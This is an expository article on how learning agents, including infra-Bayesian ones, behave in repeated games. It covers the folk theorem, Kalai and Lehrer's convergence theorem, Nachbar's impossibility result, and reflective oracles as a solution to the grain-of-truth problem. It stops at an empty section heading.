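# Infra-Bayesian agents in games: learning, equilibrium and bargaining

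## Repeated games, beliefs and infra-Bayesian hypotheses

Two learning programs play the same game against each other repeatedly. Neither knows at the start how the other behaves, and both change their behaviour as they learn, so each has to learn about an opponent that is also learning. Game theory and learning theory each cover part of this situation. Game theory describes which combinations of strategies are stable, mostly for players who already know each other's strategies. Learning theory describes how an agent comes to do well in an unknown environment, but mostly one that isn't itself learning.

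Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents that cannot fully model their environment. An infra-Bayesian agent holds hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and it judges each course of action by the worst that the undescribed part could do. In a game, an obvious choice is to leave the behavior of another learner undescribed. Researchers have proved theorems about one such agent facing an arbitrary opponent, but much of the work on several such agents together consists of sketches and conjectures.

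### Repeated games

A repeated game consists of a one-shot game, the stage game, that the same players play again and again. In each round they choose actions at the same time, see what everybody chose and collect a payoff. The history is the record of all past rounds. A policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is a rule that gives, for every possible history, a probability for each action. A player whose payoffs are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted utility

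U = (1 − γ) Σ γⁿ rₙ

where the sum runs over all rounds n = 0, 1, 2, … and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. The factor (1 − γ) turns the sum into a weighted average, so a player who gets 2 in every round has a utility of exactly 2. As γ approaches 1, any fixed number of early rounds stops mattering, and a learner can afford to experiment.

A best response to the other players' policies is a policy that earns the most against them. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by deviating alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Neither equilibrium nor efficiency implies the other, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from trying to achieve both.

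Two more numbers describe a player's bargaining floor. The maximin payoff is the most a player can secure whatever the others do. The minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds optimally to them. The two are equal in two-player games if players may randomize, but they can differ in games with three or more players.

### Three games and two strategies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player cooperates or defects. One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the mirror image.

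| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. It is also the only outcome that isn't Pareto-efficient. The maximin and minimax payoffs are both 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 and keeps the opponent to at most 1.

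In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, and the second gets the reverse. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. A predictable player can lose every round, but one who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability gets 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. This is both the maximin and the minimax payoff.

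In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 2. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 1 regardless of what the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. The first is better for both hunters, but only hunting hare guarantees a hunter the maximin payoff of 1.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against either strategy, always cooperating earns a utility of 2. Always defecting earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a utility of 3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ, which exceeds 2 only if γ is below 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, a player can also alternate between defection and cooperation. This earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and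 so on, for a utility of 3/(1 + γ), which also exceeds 2 only if γ is below 1/2. So when γ is at least 1/2, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, and so are two grim-trigger players. Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium at any γ.

### The folk theorem

Such a mix of good and bad equilibria is typical of repeated games, and the folk theorem describes the range of payoffs they can produce. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version with a very short proof. If the players can jointly achieve a combination of average payoffs, using a public lottery if necessary, and it gives each of them more than their minimax payoff, then some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs, provided the players are patient enough. In this equilibrium, everyone follows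 a pattern of play that produces the payoffs. If one player deviates, the others switch permanently to the actions that hold the deviator to the minimax payoff. A patient player loses more from this punishment than any single deviation can gain them.

Grim trigger can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a credible threat, even though punishing forever can hurt the punisher too, because the punishment is mutual defection, which is itself an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in two-player games the full folk theorem still holds when punishing must also be in the punishers' interest. The infinite horizon matters because if both players know which round is the last, the only equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is defection throughout.

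Rasmusen (1992) sums up the theorem as saying that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, with the various versions differing over what "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" mean. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, "many" includes 2 for each player. It includes 1.2 for each, which is barely better than constant defection. It also includes 2.4 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, which they get if both cooperate in six rounds out of ten and only the first defects in the other four. This last outcome is just as Pareto-efficient as full cooperation, so a preference for efficiency doesn't decide between them either. (In matching pennies the theorem is empty: no outcome gives both players more than 1/2.)

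The theorem therefore identifies which arrangements would be stable once in place, but there are far too many of them for it to predict what players will do. It also assumes that each player knows the other's policy, including the punishments that never happen. A theory of learning would have to explain how players who start without this knowledge reach one of these equilibria, and which one they reach.

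### Bayesian learning and realizability

The standard account of learning starts from a set of environments. An environment gives the probability of each possible observation, given the history and the agent's next action. In a game, the observation is the other player's move. A Bayesian learner has a prior over these environments, updates it by Bayes' rule and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Suppose a learner thinks that its opponent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, with probability 1/2 each. The learner can tell which from the opponent's first move, and it plays a best response from then on.

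The usual measure of success is regret, which is the utility of the best policy for the true environment minus the utility of the learner's policy there. A set of environments is learnable if there are policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the set as γ approaches 1. Some sets are not learnable because they contain traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. Grim trigger is a trap for anyone who experiments with defection. No policy has low regret against both grim trigger and an opponent that cooperates forever only with somebody who defects in the first round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an expository essay on the AI Alignment community's forums, notes that neither theory has a good account of how to handle traps.

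All of these guarantees also require realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, low regret on the hypotheses guarantees very little. The same essay gives an example that carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that under every hypothesis, the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability in each round, independently of everything else. The learner's policy is to cooperate as long as the opponent strictly alternates between cooperation and defection, and to defect forever once the alternation breaks. Under each hypothesis the alternation soon breaks by chance, so the policy has almost no regret. But against an opponent who alternates whatever the learner does, the policy cooperates forever and earns 1 less in each round than it would by defecting. Adding alternation to the hypotheses does not solve the problem, because some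 other regular pattern outside them will cause the same kind of loss.

Realizability may be a tolerable idealization for an agent that interacts only with a simple machine, but it is much harder to defend when the agent faces other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that it requires the agent to be more expressive than its environment. It therefore fails when the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner, for instance when Alice and Bob run similar source code or when Bob can predict what Alice will do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself, and none can fully describe an equally complex opponent. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a natural class of policies in which players can learn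 each other's policies without their own policies leaving the class.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism responds by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability for every bit, including those the agent can't predict, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that every second bit is 0 and leave the others open.

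Such a hypothesis uses credal sets, which are nonempty, closed and convex sets of probability distributions. For an event with two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, say from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent assigns no probabilities within the interval, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. The agent can still hold an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple stateless problems and keeps the two kinds of uncertainty strictly separate. The agent averages over hypotheses using its prior and takes the worst case over the distributions in each credal set.

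The worst case is modeled as an imagined adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the distributions that are worst for the agent over the whole course of play, within the limits set by the hypothesis. Murphy need not minimize the agent's payoff in every round, and may treat the agent well for a while to teach it a wrong lesson. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy that does best against Murphy. Requiring the set of distributions to be convex doesn't change the worst-case expected payoff, because a mixture of distributions never has an expected payoff below the lowest of theirs.

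Write H for a hypothesis, understood as the set of all environments μ that satisfy it, and U(π, μ) for the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. The value V(H) is the highest utility that any policy can guarantee against every environment in H. The infra-Bayesian regret of π is

Reg(π, H) = V(H) − min U(π, μ)

with the minimum over all μ in H. If the true environment satisfies H, an agent with low regret gets at least V(H), less that regret. Realizability has shrunk to the demand that some useful hypothesis be true as far as it goes.

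For example, an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may hypothesize that its opponent cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round, and may do anything otherwise. After a round in which the agent cooperated, the credal set contains only the distribution that assigns probability 1 to cooperation. In the first round, and after each round in which the agent defected, it contains every distribution over the two moves.

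If the agent always cooperates, the hypothesis doesn't constrain the first round, so Murphy has the opponent defect and the agent gets 0. From the second round on, the hypothesis requires the opponent to cooperate and the agent gets 2 each round, for a utility of 2γ. If the agent always defects, the hypothesis never constrains the opponent, and the agent gets 1. The remaining option worth checking is to alternate, starting with cooperation. This yields payoffs of 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, for a utility of 3γ/(1 + γ), which is less than 2γ when γ is above 1/2. So when γ is above 1/2, the agent cooperates throughout and V(H) = 2γ. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee is 1.8 and constant defection has a regret of 0.8.

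The agent reaches this conclusion without assuming anything about how the opponent punishes defection or modelling how the opponent thinks. Tit-for-tat satisfies the hypothesis, and so does a player who copies cooperation but answers defection with an uncomputable sequence of moves. Grim trigger violates it by continuing to defect against an agent who defected once and then went back to cooperating, but an agent who never defects will never observe the violation.

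An unconditional cooperator also satisfies the hypothesis, but against it the agent settles for about 2 when constant defection would earn 3. Adding hypotheses can help. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, observe that several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and that an agent with low regret on all of them gets at least roughly the highest value that any true one guarantees. If the agent also has the hypothesis "my opponent always cooperates", whose value is 3, it can defect until the opponent first defects, and cooperate from then on. It then earns 3 against the unconditional cooperator, and if that hypothesis is false, a patient agent loses almost nothing by trying it. Haggling, a proposed algorithm for reaching cooperation, moves from higher-value hypotheses to lower-value ones in this way.

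V(H) is a weaker benchmark for regret than the best action in hindsight, which other theories of learning use. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision problems in which hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the length of the task. Measuring regret against V(H) avoids this problem.

It also permits some foolish behaviour. Suppose an agent follows the earlier policy of cooperating for as long as its opponent strictly alternates, and each fixed probability of cooperation is replaced by an interval. Murphy, who is free to do anything, could then keep the alternation going forever. The agent would get 0 and 2 in turn, an average of 1, which is also what Murphy could hold it to by always defecting. The policy therefore still has almost no regret by the infra-Bayesian measure, although an agent that defected against the same alternating opponent would average 2. The flaw shows up as regret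 only if the agent also has a hypothesis that captures the opponent's good behaviour, such as "my opponent cooperates in every second round". *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* argues that such a hypothesis can be quite incomplete and still serve this purpose, but nobody has yet specified which collection of hypotheses would be rich enough in general.

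## Why Bayesian players fail to learn each other

The grain-of-truth problem grew out of a theorem in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). The theorem shows that Bayesian players can start with different and partly mistaken beliefs about each other and still end up playing close to an equilibrium, provided their beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Much of the later work is about how players could come to hold such beliefs without somebody building the equilibrium into them beforehand.

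### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the strategies the others might be using, and picks a best response to that prior. The player needs no separate learning rule, because its strategy specifies how to act after every history, and a best response to the prior remains a best response to the updated beliefs after any history the player thought possible.

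The strategies that the players actually chose generate the true distribution P over infinite courses of play. A player's own strategy, combined with its beliefs about the others, generates the distribution Q that this player expects. Kalai and Lehrer assume that P is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's Q, which means that any event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. This holds if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, which is a positive weight λ, however small, on the strategies that the others are actually using.

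A grain of truth limits a player's forecasting errors because Q gives every history at least λ times its true probability. If the opponent has two actions, the squared errors in the player's round-by-round forecasts add up, on average, to at most ½ ln(1/λ) over the infinite game. For λ = 1/1000 this is about 3.5, so the forecast can be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity alone is enough for merging, which means that, with probability 1, the player's forecast of the entire rest of the game comes arbitrarily close to the truth.

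Players who best-respond to nearly correct forecasts are nearly best-responding to each other, at least along the actual course of play. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, states the precise conclusion that, for every ε > 0 and almost every course of play, from some round on the distribution of future play is always within ε of one that some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce.

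The equilibrium is one of the repeated game, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is an efficient one among the huge range that the folk theorem describes. Play need not even settle near a single equilibrium. Levy points out that players may rotate among several.

The players' beliefs also become accurate only about things that happen. A player who expects the opponent to play grim trigger, and therefore never defects, will never find out whether the opponent would forgive a defection. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains how Kalai and Lehrer get around this problem. They change what the strategies prescribe after histories that never occur, to match what the players believe. The changed strategies form an approximate equilibrium and produce the same play as the originals.

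Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must eventually resemble an exact equilibrium, and Levy shows that it need not. In the n-th of a series of rare rounds in his six-player example, most of the players wrongly give probability δₙ³ to a particular move by one player. This tiny error allows four of them to randomize with probability 1/2 + δₙ instead of 1/2. The δₙ shrink fast enough that their cubes have a finite sum, which preserves the grain of truth. But their squares have an infinite sum, so an observer of the whole infinite game could tell the play apart from any exact equilibrium with certainty. The payoffs in this example are very special, and Levy leaves open whether the same can happen in typical games.

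### A class of strategies that works

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated their condition with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) works through the example. Let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Then g₀ always defects, and g∞ is grim trigger.

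Suppose a player's prior covers exactly these strategies. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the player expects defection and defects too. Before that, it only has to decide when to defect first. For example, if it is fairly sure that the opponent will defect in round t, a patient player will want to defect in round t − 1. Whatever it decides, its strategy is one of the gₜ. The class therefore contains a best response to every prior over it, and if both priors give positive weight to every gₜ, both players have a grain of truth.

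A smaller version with only g₀ and g∞ shows how much the outcome depends on the prior. Let q be the prior weight on grim trigger and let γ = 0.9. Playing grim trigger earns 2 against grim trigger and 0.9 against constant defection, for an expected utility of 0.9 + 1.1q. Always defecting earns 1.2 and 1 respectively, for an expected utility of 1 + 0.2q. Grim trigger is better if q is above 1/9. Two players with q = 1/5 therefore cooperate forever and get 2 each, while two players with q = 1/10 defect forever and get 1 each. In both cases each player correctly identifies the other's strategy after one round, so the second pair ends up in a bad equilibrium even though learning succeeds.

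The class is also very narrow. It contains neither tit-for-tat nor an unconditional cooperator, so a player with this prior cannot represent an opponent who forgives.

### Best responses that leave the class

In matching pennies, an equally simple class of strategies already fails. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. Suppose each player assigns each strategy probability 1/3. If the opponent shows heads in the first round, the probability of "always heads" rises to 2/3 and the probability of the coin toss stays at 1/3. The player now expects heads with probability 5/6 and should choose accordingly. But none of the three strategies reacts to the opponent's moves, so the class does not contain a best response that adapts in this way.

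An obvious best response is to start with either side and then play as if the opponent will always repeat its first move. Suppose both players do this and both begin with heads. The first player, who wants to match, continues with heads. The second, who wants to mismatch, switches to tails and wins every round from then on. The first player has now seen both heads and tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it is certain that its opponent is tossing a coin. It therefore believes that its own moves make no difference, and it may keep showing heads while the opponent keeps showing tails. It then gets 0 in each round, although tossing a coin would secure an average of 1/2.

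This class includes the equilibrium of matching pennies, in which both players toss coins, and two coin tossers would satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. But if a player gives either constant strategy any positive probability, some other strategy is better than tossing a coin in every round, so the players would have to be in equilibrium before the game began.

Enlarging the class does not help. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers players who are sure that their opponent tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. With a uniform prior over the bias, a player who has seen k heads in n rounds forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The player's best response to this forecast is to show one particular side, which depends on the history, unless both sides are equally good. Each player therefore wrongly believes that the other ignores the past. The same problem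 arises with strategies that remember only the last m rounds, because the best response needs a longer memory, and with strategies that a computer program can carry out, because no program can carry out the best response.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior lets a player learn to predict every strategy in it. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who works out the forecast and plays the move with the lowest forecast probability. In a game with two actions, the forecast therefore gives the actual move a probability of at most 1/2 in every round.

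### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar turned these observations into a general theorem (1997) and later published a stronger version (2005). The theorem concerns two sets of strategies, one for each player, containing the strategies that the opponent regards as possible. Learnability means that if both players use strategies from these sets, each comes to predict the other's next move as well as if it knew the other's strategy, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds. Consistency means that each player's set contains a best response to that player's own beliefs, or an arbitrarily good approximation to one.

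The remaining conditions prevent the sets from being chosen in a way that builds in an equilibrium. Caution requires that if a strategy is in a set, so are its trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged. Symmetry requires that each strategy in one player's set has a counterpart in the other's. Purity requires that for each randomizing strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves to which the original gives a probability above some fixed minimum. These conditions are modest enough that the set consisting of "always heads" and "always tails" meets them, as does the set of all strategies below any standard bound on complexity. The grim-trigger class does not, because exchanging cooperation and defection in grim trigger gives a strategy outside the class.

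In matching pennies, learnability, caution, symmetry and purity together rule out consistency. Take any strategy s in the first player's set that doesn't randomize. By caution and symmetry, the second player's set contains a strategy that computes what s is about to do and shows the opposite side. Nachbar calls it the evil twin of s. If the two meet, the first player gets 0 in every round, and by learnability it comes to expect this. But it could get at least 1/2 by tossing a coin, so continuing with s isn't optimal, and s can't be a best response. The same holds for every non-randomizing strategy in the set. If a randomizing strategy in the set were a best response, every non-randomizing strategy that it mixes over would be one too, and by purity one of those is in the set, which contradicts the previous step. So the set contains no best response, and consistency fails.

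The proof works at any level of patience for games where the most a player can secure with a single fixed action is less than its minimax payoff. In matching pennies, a fixed action secures 0 and the minimax payoff is 1/2. If the players are impatient, the proof also works for every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. The stag hunt meets only the second condition. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets neither condition, since defection is dominant and secures the minimax payoff. In the games the theorem covers, it holds even if players only approximately optimize.

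The theorem rules out models in which players have open-minded beliefs, learn from play and also optimize within what they consider possible, but play may still converge. *Belief Learning* notes that players who respond to observed frequencies, like those above who estimate a coin's bias, approach equilibrium in many games when they optimize approximately, although their beliefs violate consistency. But if learnability and consistency both hold in one of these games, the players' beliefs must exclude some strategies that are no stranger than the ones they allow, and this exclusion is a milder form of the prior agreement that learning was supposed to explain.

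### Randomly perturbed payoffs

Nachbar's argument depends on which strategies a player regards as possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, get a related result for any beliefs and any way of learning from observed moves. They start from a game like matching pennies and add a small random number to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. Each player sees only its own payoffs.

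Consider players who care only about the current round. After ten rounds, say, the second player forecasts heads with probability 0.127. It is willing to randomize only if heads and tails give it exactly the same expected payoff:

0.127 u(H,H) + 0.873 u(H,T) = 0.127 u(T,H) + 0.873 u(T,T)

Here u is the second player's payoff, with that player's own move written first. The history and the player's initial beliefs determine the forecast, while the payoffs come from an independent continuous draw, so the payoffs satisfy this equation with probability zero. There are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that the player is ever exactly indifferent is also zero. The same holds for the first player.

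So both players choose heads or tails without randomizing in every round. If both forecasts were nearly right, the first player would match the second's move, and the second would avoid matching the first's. These can't both happen, so at least one player makes a bad forecast in every round.

The proof is harder for patient players, because they might follow predictable conditional patterns and their indifference no longer reduces to a linear equation. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than its equilibrium payoff. But a player who could foresee the other's next move would earn noticeably more by exploiting it and then tossing coins for the rest of the game. Good forecasts are therefore possible only if both players randomize for arbitrarily long stretches, and payoffs that leave them indifferent for so long again have probability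 zero. Foster and Young conclude that, for sufficiently small payoff perturbations, with probability 1 at least one player's average squared forecasting error does not go to zero, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds at any fixed level of patience and for any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action.

An outside observer may still see something that looks like equilibrium. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies can approach one half even though nobody ever randomizes. *Belief Learning* considers players who do know how each other's strategies depend on payoffs. A player's deterministic moves then look random to anyone who doesn't know its exact payoffs. The opponent keeps learning about these payoffs, but never enough to determine the next move. This result depends on the payoffs having a continuous distribution.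 If exact matching pennies instead has positive probability and the players learn to predict each other, their actual behavior approaches coin tossing.

### Weakening the conditions

Norman (2022), *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires too much learning, and that players need to be able to predict only the play that results when both of them optimize. For example, two drivers might each choose a side of the road, with both getting 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. An evil twin in this game always picks the opposite side from the other driver, so it also gets 0. No optimizing driver would behave that way, so players don't need to be able to learn it.

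With this weaker condition, Norman obtains a positive result for coordination games whose stage-game equilibria are exactly the outcomes where both players choose the same action. Each player starts with a uniform prior over all strategies with memory up to some sufficiently long bound. Some approximately optimal strategies in this class have the players randomize until they match and then keep matching, so play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players must know the memory bound, because otherwise an opponent could keep producing new behavior forever.

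The stag hunt meets these conditions, but the result doesn't show whether the hunters end up hunting stag or hare. Norman's other example, which he takes from Alvaro Sandroni, does end in the best outcome for both players, because each starts with a prior belief that the other will reciprocate.

Matching pennies remains a problem because an opponent who always mismatches is doing what is best for itself. Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius rather than an evil twin. He proves that the impossibility result still holds in this game if players are impatient enough. It also holds at any level of patience if optimal play gives every action positive probability at all times.

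Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, gives up exact optimization instead. His players maximize their expected payoff plus a small bonus for randomizing, such as a multiple of the entropy of their next move. A small error in a forecast therefore changes their behavior only slightly. For example, suppose a short-sighted first player in matching pennies forecasts that the opponent will play heads with probability 0.51. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the first player plays heads with probability about 0.55, whereas an exact optimizer would play heads for certain. Foster and Young's indifference argument no longer applies, because players randomize whether or not they are indifferent.

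For any ε and any upper limit on patience, Noguchi constructs priors with which such players almost surely reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in any stage game, if the bonuses are small enough. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. For any given prior, his construction also includes one that approximately learns to predict everything the given prior could. He concludes that Foster and Young's result depends on perfect rationality. Nachbar's result still holds when players optimize only approximately, but in Noguchi's view it doesn't rule out convergence, because Nachbar's definition of learnability requires a player to predict the opponent under many strategies that the player won't use.

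This positive result is much more general than Norman's, but it requires carefully engineered priors. The priors build in a procedure of randomly picking a hypothesis about the opponent, testing it and replacing it if it fails, and each player must expect the others to behave this way. The construction shows that suitable beliefs exist, but it gives little reason to expect that two separately designed learners would have them. It again leaves open which equilibrium they would reach.

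Norman and Noguchi still require each player to eventually predict the other. Wyeth and colleagues keep this requirement and exact Bayesian optimization, and they obtain a large class of strategies with a grain of truth by letting strategies consult a reflective oracle. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests that infra-Bayesian players could instead use only partial models of their opponents.

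## Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Suppose two programs play one round of matching pennies, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. Unlimited computing power would not help, because, as in Foster and Young's argument, two deterministic players of this game cannot predict each other correctly and both respond well.

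In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions programs cannot answer by themselves. A halting oracle, for instance, reports whether a given program ever stops. A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but generally not another program that uses the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that use it and avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

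### What the oracle answers

A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give two rules for the answer:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
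- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or randomize. For a program that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the only such case is when p equals the probability that the program outputs 1.

The oracle has more freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5, and it is free in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which requires a single threshold in this range at which the answers switch from yes to no. If the threshold is 0.45, the oracle treats T as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55, dividing the 0.2 probability of never stopping between the two outputs. This division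 is arbitrary, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) regard as a conceptual drawback in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, although their own alternative makes all players share one prior.

Let T be a program that queries the oracle on whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own source code.) Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes and a would be 1. If a were above 1/2, T would output 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer no and a would be 0. The only consistent value is a = 1/2, where T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomize.

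Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. This needs proof because the answers about one program can affect the behavior of many others. Any assignment of answer probabilities determines how all programs behave, and this behavior determines which answers the rules permit. A reflective oracle is an assignment that the rules permit, given the behavior it produces.

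### From predictions to choices

A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions without getting caught in the regress. Suppose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two actions have expected payoffs u₁ and u₀. The player constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player then asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. E can run the opponent's program without running forever, because that program also just queries the oracle once and stops.

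In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player's expected payoff is b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability b. The second player's expected payoff is 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above 1/2, the first player would certainly show heads, the second would then certainly show tails, and b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make b equal 1. So b must be 1/2, which is possible only if a is also 1/2.

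Fallenstein and colleagues show that players of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any one-shot game, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In the stag hunt, both hunters hunt stag under one oracle and hare under another, although their programs and payoffs do not change.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Small classes of strategies with a grain of truth are fragile. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that Kalai and Lehrer's class of grim-trigger strategies loses its grain of truth when tit-for-tat is added. A player who defected early because it expected the opponent to do so soon may then want to return to cooperation in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

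Wyeth and colleagues instead use the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, because a program can ignore the oracle.

To put a prior on this class, a player needs a list of its members. A player can easily list all programs T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, but some of them never stop and so don't specify a strategy, and no ordinary program can reliably identify these. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program Tₖ on the list corresponds to a strategy πₖ. A program can find the probabilities of πₖ by bisection. It checks with the oracle whether a probability exceeds 1/2, then whether it exceeds 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and each further check halves the remaining range.

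Now give each πₖ a positive weight wₖ, such as 1/2ᵏ, so that the weights add up to 1. The mixture ζ is the strategy that makes a sequence of moves h with probability

ζ(h) = Σ wₖ πₖ(h)

where πₖ(h) is the probability that πₖ makes those moves, given what the other players do. A program with the oracle can calculate this sum to any precision, because the terms far down the list have little weight, so ζ is itself in the class. And ζ(h) is at least wₖ πₖ(h) for every k. A player who expects its opponent to play ζ therefore has a grain of truth about every strategy in the class.

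The class must also contain a best response to ζ. A program can calculate the expected utility of each action to any precision, because discounting makes distant rounds negligible. Ordinary programs fail because, however many digits they calculate, they can't distinguish a tie from a very small difference. With the oracle, a program can compare two actions with a single query, as in the one-shot game, and in a tie either answer will do. So the class contains a best response.

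Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the class violates purity, meaning that some of its randomizing strategies have no suitable deterministic counterpart. One such strategy uses the oracle in round t to find what program Tₜ would do at this point, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list of programs. If it is T₅₀, for example, then in round 50 it makes a move that the randomizing strategy plays with probability 0. The class meets Nachbar's other conditions. Deterministic best responses to ζ exist, but Leike and colleagues note that they typically lie outside the class.

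### Bayesian players who know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies with this class. Wyeth and colleagues consider players in the theorem's setting who each expect the others to play ζ and choose a best response from the class. For every ε, their play eventually resembles some ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up approximately tossing fair coins. A Bayesian player never has to randomize, so the randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties.

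Foster and Young's argument against exact ties doesn't apply here, because the payoffs have to be computable and a continuous draw almost never produces computable numbers. Wyeth and colleagues also argue informally that the oracle can create ties. The mixture ζ includes programs that sometimes fail to stop, and the way the oracle fills in their missing probabilities can shift a player's forecast to exactly the point where the player is indifferent.

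Leike and colleagues announced convergence for known games in 2016, treating it as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They defined a class of environments but did not construct the matching class of strategies or prove that it meets the theorem's conditions. The later paper, which shares two authors with theirs, does both. It also corrects their claim that every player must know the others to be Bayesian.

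### Players who do not know the game

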